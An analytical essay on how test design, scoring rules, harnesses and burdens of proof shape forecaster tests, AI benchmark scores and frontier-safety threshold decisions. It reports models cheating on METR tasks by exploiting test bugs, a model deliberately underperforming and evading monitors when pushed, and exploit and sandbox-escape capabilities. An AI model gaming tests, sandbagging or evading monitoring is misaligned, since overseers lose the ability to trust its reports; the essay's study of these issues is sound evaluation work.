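Both theories failed on something their supporters had called important, yet the consortium gave no overall verdict. It invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and supporters of each theory added their own interpretations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data.

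The dispute continued partly because a failed prediction can have several causes. Only 12 of the electrodes inside patients' skulls were in the early visual areas where integrated information theory predicted a lasting link, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's supporters can reasonably say that this was too weak a test of its prediction. The missing burst in the prefrontal cortex is harder to excuse, because the same method found strong activity there when the image appeared. Supporters of either theory could also give up its claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and keep its central idea.

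The registered measure of the links between areas also proved doubtful, because it compares the timing of brain waves, which noise easily obscures. Ferrante and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on the strength of the waves, and in the electrode data its results fitted the workspace theory. They reported both measures and labelled the new one exploratory, which is the right way to handle a doubtful criterion. The exploratory result deserves less weight, because they tried the new measure after the registered one had supported neither theory.

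The plan gave some predictions more weight than others, but it had no formula for combining them into a verdict. Ferrante and colleagues say that the field urgently needs one. Each side could register how likely it considers each result. Suppose supporters of the workspace theory had given the missing burst a 90% chance of appearing if the theory was true, and everyone had agreed on 30% if it was false. The burst's absence would then be seven times as likely if the theory was false (0.7/0.1). If the supporters had said only 60%, the factor would be 1.75 (0.7/0.4). These probabilities are also judgments, but each side would have to state them before knowing which would count against its theory.

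Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since published a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Announcing a test in advance prevents the tester from adjusting it, but also lets a forecaster prepare for it. Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that someone who knows nothing about the events can prepare well enough to pass a very wide class of tests.

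Suppose Bob forecasts the probability of rain every day, and Alice checks whether his average forecast matches the share of days on which it rained. Bob forecasts 50% on the first day. After that, he forecasts 0% whenever his past forecasts add up to more than the number of rainy days so far, and 100% whenever they add up to less.

| Day | Bob's forecast | Weather | Sum of forecasts minus rainy days |
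|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | −0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | Dry | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0% | Dry | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | Rain | −0.5 |
| 5 | 100% | Dry | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0% | Rain | −0.5 |

The difference is never more than half a day, regardless of the weather. After 100 days, Bob's average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share, even though he was completely confident and wrong on four of the first six days.

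Alice could design a stricter test, but Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that this won't help if three assumptions hold:

- The test rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.
- Alice's verdict depends only on what has happened and on the forecasts that Bob has actually made.
- Bob knows the test, or at least the odds with which Alice will pick each possible test.

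If a fully informed forecaster passes the test at least 95% of the time, Bob can pass it almost 95% of the time by drawing his forecasting rule from a suitable probability distribution. This holds whatever the weather turns out to be and however long Alice keeps testing.

A simpler example explains much of the result. Suppose it rains on either 90% or 10% of days, and Bob doesn't know which. He announces that a coin toss decided between the two, and he updates his forecasts as he observes the weather. His theory could be true, so Alice's test must fail him no more than 5% of the time if it is. That failure rate is the average of the rates under the two kinds of weather, so neither rate can exceed 10%.

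With a thousand possible climates, this argument no longer protects Bob against each one. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore treat the test as a game in which Nature picks the weather and Bob picks a theory. If Bob knew the odds of Nature picking each sequence, he could announce them and pass. The minimax theorem for such games then implies that he has a random strategy that works almost as well without knowing those odds.

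The result concerns whether a forecaster passes a fixed standard, and an ignorant forecaster who passes may still forecast poorly. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration, which anyone can fake. They split the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty for failing to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The earlier forecaster who always gave rain a 30% chance was perfectly calibrated but would incur the second penalty, because those forecasts didn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

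Alice could require a Brier score below 0.15. That would usually stop an ignorant forecaster, but it would also fail an honest expert asked about coin tosses, where nobody can expect to do better than 0.25. With such a test, we can no longer assume that informed forecasters will pass whatever the true probabilities are. The same was true of the matching tests of astrologers, because an astrologer who honestly said that charts reveal nothing would have failed. This limitation is reasonable when the practitioner claims to do better than chance.

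### Why a rival helps

Alice can also avoid the result by comparing two forecasters. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. In their test, an expert's reputation rises whenever he gave what happened a higher probability than his rival did.

Suppose an expert gives 90% to the more likely weather each day for 20 days and is right on 18 of them, while her rival always says 50%. Her forecasts gave the whole record a probability about 1,600 times higher than his did (1.8¹⁸ × 0.2²). When forecasters are compared with rivals, an ignorant one has to sound plausible and also do as well as someone who knows the answer.

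The comparison can't detect a forecaster who starts out ignorant but learns fast. Suppose it rains on 90% of days, as the expert believes, and Bob starts by giving equal weight to her theory and to the theory that it rains on 10% of days. He forecasts a 50% chance of rain on the first day, 82% after one wet day and 89% after two. Because he gave her theory half the weight, the probability she assigns to the whole record can never be more than twice his. After a few days his forecasts are nearly as good as hers, so Alice loses little by trusting him.

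*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. If one expert gives a 70% chance of rain on a set of days and another gives 40%, the share of rainy days can't match both. An expert who knows the truth will pass, and ignorant ones will fail except in a small set of situations. If none of the experts knows the truth, a similar test can still stop them all from passing by strategy, but it would also fail some experts who did know it.

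If Alice has only one expert, she could demand a complete theory on the first day instead of just daily forecasts. The theory would have to include what he would predict after weather that never happens, and Olszewski and Sandroni point out that many experts don't claim to know that much. She could also test him against her own initial beliefs. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that this usually separates informed experts from ignorant ones, but the test fails an informed expert when Alice would soon have learned the same probabilities without him. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on what happens. Such a contract can attract experts and deter charlatans if the experts can gather more information before they forecast.

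### Preregistering tests of AI systems

Machine-learning researchers have been slower than psychologists to adopt preregistration, though several have proposed it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) suggests questions for a form to register studies in natural language processing. A workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 reviewed proposals for experiments before the researchers had any results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a short template, intended partly to stop people from reusing test data without noticing, and describes a trial of it with machine-learning researchers.

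An entry for an AI evaluation has to fix details that an experiment in psychology doesn't have. These include the exact version of the model, the instructions it gets, the number of attempts, and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory). The entry should also say when the evaluator may repeat an attempt for technical reasons. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and the evaluator finds a technical excuse to repeat one in five of its failures but never repeats a success. The model's measured success rate rises from 50% to 55%.

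AI tests are easy to run, so an evaluator can run one privately, see the result and then "preregister" the test. A registry can't detect this. Filing the entry before the model's release helps, unless the evaluator has early access. A stronger safeguard is to have someone else write the tasks after the evaluator has filed the entry.

Evaluators can also record what people expect. For a 2025 experiment on whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers, METR collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. Economists expected the tools to cut working time by 39%, and the programmers expected 24%. The tools made the work take 19% longer. Without the recorded forecasts, people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected the slowdown.

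If evaluators publish the tasks in advance, developers could train their models on them. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing only the criteria, the rubric, the rules for repeats and a hash of the tasks. After the test, they can release the tasks so that anyone can check them against the hash.

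## AI test scores that depend on the evaluator's choices

Registering an AI test in advance stops the evaluator from changing the rules later, but she still has to choose them. In 2026 one such choice increased an estimate of a model's abilities more than twentyfold, and another raised a score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### Counting the runs in which a model cheated

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. People do the tasks first, and the time they need becomes the task's length. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which gives its chance of completing a task of length *t*:

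$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β measures how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon describes how long people take to do the tasks, not how long the model runs.

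In June METR (2026) published *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, about an OpenAI model. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

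| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

To see how the same runs can give such different results, suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths.

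| Task length | Solved within the rules | Passed by cheating | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Fitting the curve gives a horizon of about 7 hours if cheating counts as failure, 15 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and 180 hours if cheating counts as success. The last figure is more than five times the length of the longest tasks, which take 32 hours. Under that scoring, the model passes 70% of even those tasks, so the curve reaches 50% only far beyond the data. METR's real tests have a similar weakness, because only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

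METR normally counts cheating as failure, since the model didn't do the work the task called for. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this rule can make it look less capable than it is. Counting cheating runs as successes makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether the program passes its tests, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do on a job with no loophole.

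Leaving the runs out causes the same problem as annulling forecast questions, because the missing runs aren't a random sample. In the example, the model cheated most on the longest tasks, so only four of the ten runs on those tasks remain. METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks this way.

Of the three rules, the failure rule best predicts how much honest work a user will get. Someone worried about what the model could do can treat 11.3 hours as a low estimate if METR caught nearly all the cheating, since any it missed counted as success under every rule. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so an evaluator who worded them differently might have had fewer doubtful runs to classify.

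The rule can also affect how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR had estimated "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. The other two estimates for Sol are well above that, but they wouldn't prove that Sol was ahead because 16 hours is only a minimum.

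METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This judgment is sensible but relies partly on the assumption that progress didn't suddenly speed up, which is one of the things the test was supposed to check.

### Two harnesses for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives the model's September 2026 results on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and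 summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in each column, and they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

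ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also argues that a machine with general intelligence should solve the games under these conditions. A more elaborate harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness that ARC Prize built to contain as much human intelligence as possible.

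The case for the Provider Adapter is that the simple interface puts some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its own products keep it. With reasoning kept and automatic summaries turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

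In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguished these settings from a harness built for the benchmark. He would rule out a harness that contains knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the evaluator clearly reports the settings and costs.

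The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone choosing a model to use through OpenAI's software. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with models that ran on the Standard harness, though it partly measures how well a model takes notes. A fair comparison under the second approach would need an equally good adapter for every company. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A large advantage for one company's model might therefore come from the harness its engineers built.

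Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits that it did too. The two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model accounts for 55 points of the apparent 92-point gain. The other 37 points came from also changing the harness.

OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol also isn't directly comparable with the 30.2% for Opus 5, because the Sol figure comes from the public games and the Opus 5 figure from the unpublished ones. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder and that it expects higher scores on the unpublished ones, but on the Standard harness Sol did better on the public games.

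Even with the same harness, the choice of games can change the comparison. Opus 5 easily led ARC-AGI-3 in July, when Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%. But Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and another company's model on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell.

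### Tests that reject correct programs

Automatic grading still depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real software problems, and a program checks each fix by running tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

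If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. In practice, a faulty test will accept some correct programs. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions, and a programmer could pick that name by luck. A model could also remember the name, since the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A high score on such tests could therefore reflect memory as much as skill.

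The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones that models often failed, where faulty tests were most likely. In a second audit in 2026, it found tests with the same fault in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in attributing failures to faulty tests, but other people can check its findings by reading the problem, the solution and the test.

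### Language models as graders

Essays and medical advice have no automatic test, so evaluators often ask another language model to grade them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of human experts. Each judge saw two answers to the same question and picked the better one or called a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The higher figures therefore describe the clearer cases, but choosing between two similar models often depends on the close ones.

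GPT-4 also had biases that a high rate of agreement can hide. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Weaker models often preferred an answer that repeated its own points in different words, though GPT-4 seldom did. An evaluator can deal with the order bias by running each comparison both ways and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict. A judge's preference for its own company's style is harder to correct, because it may remain whichever answer comes first.

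Newer models still have trouble with some kinds of judgment. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported new results from METR's tests. One new task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

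A rubric helps by breaking a broad question into narrow ones. In HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations. The grading model decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. On a sample that doctors also graded, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Someone still has to choose the criteria and their point values, and a grader who applies the rubric perfectly will reproduce any mistake in those choices.

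### How a rubric can change the winner

Suppose two models each write ten legal memos, and each memo has ten requirements. Model A meets nine requirements in every memo. Model B meets all ten requirements in six memos and five requirements in the other four memos.

| | Average share of requirements met | Memos that meet every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% |

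Model A scores higher if the rubric gives partial credit, but Model B scores higher if only complete memos count. Evaluators use both kinds of rubric. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a professional-work benchmark that gives partial credit and a legal benchmark whose main score counts only submissions that meet every requirement.

Partial credit makes sense if a lawyer will check each memo and can easily add a missing point. Counting complete memos makes more sense if one omission could lose the case. The scorer could also combine the two measures. If she gives complete memos a weight of *w* and partial credit the rest, the models tie when

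$$0.9(1-w)=0.8(1-w)+0.6w$$

which gives *w* = 1/7. Model B wins whenever complete memos get more than about 14% of the weight. Readers who disagree about the right weight can still agree on the winner if they all put it above 14%, or all below.

The judges in this example agree completely about which requirements each memo meets, so their verdicts would have a kappa of 1. A reader could not tell from that kappa that the ranking depends on the rubric.

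### Experts judging open-ended work

Evaluators like tasks that a program can grade, because grading then takes little effort and gives consistent results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. In its November update, METR tried to include more of that work by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

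In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge whole research projects. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

An automatic test might have passed this work because the code ran and produced results. The authors were better qualified than most to judge whether the results answered the question, but they had spent months on their own approach and may have judged a different one too harshly. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with attempts by human researchers who hadn't seen the originals, and hide who wrote each one.

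Two projects are also too few to show how often such work would fail. Even if authors accepted 78% of such papers, they would reject both papers in a random pair about 5% of the time. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often they make them.

### Gold medals for mathematical proofs

Graders of mathematical proofs have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap, even though proofs should be easier to judge than research papers. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 by completely solving five problems. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on a score.

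The cutoff for a gold medal that year was 35 points. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's team, objected that only the olympiad's graders had the official marking guide and that OpenAI would have received silver instead of gold if it had lost a single point. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check whether they were correct. But without the official guide, they couldn't be sure whether a badly explained step would have lost a point.

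A medal claim based on the official grading deserves more trust, because the coordinators had the guide and OpenAI didn't choose or pay them. The difference between 34 and 35 points hardly matters for judging whether the model can do mathematics, and the published proofs are better evidence of that than either medal.

### Publishing only the best result

A company can also improve its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and the votes determine each model's rating. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck affects a rating, they submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored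 1,052 and 1,069.

If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each rating by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is. If quality also varies, with the same standard deviation, the highest-rated version will be about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real.

LMArena, the organisation behind the website, replied that any company could test several versions and that finding the one people like best is good for users. It also objected that a simulation in the paper treated the versions as equally good, so any advantage from picking the best looked like luck. The objection is fair, because picking the best version often does improve the model people get. Scoring the chosen version on fresh votes would remove the luck and keep the improvement. But a company that can test 27 versions still has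 an advantage over one that can test only two.

Selection is more misleading when the public can't use the version that earned the score. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena was experimental and differed from the one it released. LMArena promised to update its rules and said that Meta should have made this difference clearer.

Since then, some evaluators have set stricter conditions. ARC Prize now reports the Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. Under its policy, companies can't use its evaluations to improve a model step by step, and ARC Prize will explain any missing effort setting. But it runs each setting only once, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is luck. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in its table cost more than $17,000.

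Companies still have a lot of freedom in how they announce their own results. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found five changed figures. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. The draft journalists got before launch listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page listed 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run.

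Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation. He said that models, harnesses and grading often keep changing until just before a launch. Some of OpenAI's edits also helped its rivals. Chen proposed that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help whichever explanation is right.

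### What readers need to recalculate a score

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave the result under three counting rules. To apply a fourth rule, such as counting only the most serious cheating as failure, a reader would need to know what happened in each run.

| What the report should contain | What readers can then do |
|---|---|
| The result of every run, with the task's length or weight | Average the results differently or leave out some tasks |
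| Every run that the evaluator excluded, repeated or marked as cheating, with the reason | Count those runs as successes, failures or neither |
| Each judge's verdict on each item of the rubric | Change the points or the rule for settling disagreements |
| The model version, instructions, harness, effort setting and cost | Repeat the test or change one condition at a time |
| The number of versions and settings tested, including unpublished ones | Allow for the luck in picking the best |

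For the first three rows, readers can recalculate the score from the existing runs. Changing the harness requires new runs, because runs with one harness can't show what the model would have done with another. ARC Prize makes new runs easier by publishing its software and settings, and its replays show each move a model made. Small conventions also affect the score. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that if a model doesn't finish the test, the remaining tasks count as wrong.

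Evaluators who need to keep their tasks secret can still publish the result for each task under a code number. Readers could then reweight or exclude tasks without seeing them, although they would have to trust the evaluator's description of each task.

Readers can sometimes check a claim from a short summary. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the professional-work benchmark with partial credit. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's average covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. If those nine had counted, Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on them than on the rest to match Astra (5.5 × 122/9), so the exclusion is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. OpenAI also ran the two models at different effort settings,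 and readers can't tell from the summary how much that mattered.

Confidentiality can make this kind of check impossible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what was missing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether they would have chosen the same one as METR.

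## Judging whether an AI system has crossed a threshold

AI companies have promised extra safeguards for models that become capable of serious harm, so someone has to decide when a model has reached that point. Test scores help with that decision, but no single score is enough to make it.

### Thresholds in the developers' own words

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, given in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Anthropic criteria below come from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of its voluntary safety rules that took effect in July. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic calls the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A zero-day exploit is an attack through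 a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Threshold | Criterion | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | The model can, on its own, write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a goal | How many systems are "many", and which ones are hardened |
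| Anthropic's CB-1 | It can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Whether it replaces a leading specialist or only assists one |
| Anthropic's automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress reaches "double the rate", probably because of automation | How fast progress would have been without AI's help |

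Anthropic's footnotes make some of this wording more specific. For CB-2, the judge should imagine a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and compare the model with the best AI available in 2023. Without that fixed date, each new model could look harmless because it added little beyond what the previous one could do.

The difference between helping specialists and substituting for them has already mattered in judging whether a model crossed a threshold. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because an assistant can save a specialist months of work without being able to do the specialist's job. But two experts watching the same model could disagree about whether it was helping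 or substituting.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold.

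OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

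This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, but weaker evidence that it can do so across "many" systems and "all severity levels", because the examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also looser than the original, since it refers to attacks "without a person guiding each step", while the criterion requires no human intervention at all. A strict judge could have asked for more examples, but OpenAI's reading is reasonable. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, and a model that can break them can probably break much other software.

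The designation did not prevent OpenAI from releasing Astra two days later, but OpenAI first had to make another judgment about whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This calculation shows that a reader can't tell from the 91.5% alone whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't show that the release was a mistake, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals.

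### The burden of proof

The verdict in hard cases often depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Models above the threshold pass the company's test 80% of the time, and models below it pass 30% of the time. One rule treats a model as dangerous only if the company has shown with at least 95% confidence that it is. Another treats it as dangerous unless the company has shown with the same confidence that it isn't.

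| Results of independent tests | Chance that the model has crossed | If the company must show danger | If the company must show safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 2% | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |
| One failure | 7% | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| One pass | 40% | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| Three passes | 83% | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| Five passes | 97% | Dangerous | Dangerous |

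The rules give opposite verdicts on the same evidence in the three middle rows. If the company runs the test only once, its choice of rule determines the verdict, whether the result is a pass or a failure.

The right burden depends on the cost of each mistake. If needless safeguards cost *c* and going without necessary ones costs *m*, the company should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above

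$$\frac{c}{c+m}$$

If going without necessary safeguards is 19 times as harmful as imposing unnecessary ones, safeguards are justified once the chance that the system has crossed the threshold reaches 5%. The evidence required can therefore differ between decisions. Extra monitoring takes little effort and makes sense at a low probability, while a long delay needs stronger evidence.

OpenAI applied two burdens of proof to Astra. When it could not rule out that the model was Critical, it tightened security, monitored every use of the model as an agent and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It declared the model Critical only when it had positive evidence. If it had waited for that evidence before acting, those precautions would have started 25 days later.

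Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This was sensible given the doubt, because the precaution no longer depended on Anthropic being right about the threshold.

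It is harder to show that a model is safe if it can fail tests on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did. Suppose a model above the threshold in the earlier example sometimes hides its ability and passes only 50% of the time. One failure then leaves a 15% chance that it has crossed the threshold, instead of 7%. Deliberate underperformance doesn't weaken evidence of danger in this way, since a working exploit shows that the model can write one.

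### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's research threshold contains an exact number, double the previous rate of progress, but applying it still takes judgment. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. Someone who took it to mean twice nine, or 18-fold, would declare the threshold crossed when progress was only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

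Under the current rule, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest pace the field sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. It must also be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect now without AI's contribution. Finally, it must be plausible that automation explains much of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. In the table, the fastest past pace is set to 1.

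| Pace expected without AI's help | Actual pace | Is progress twice as fast as both? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | No, it is only 1.7 times the expected pace |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | No, it only equals the fastest past pace |

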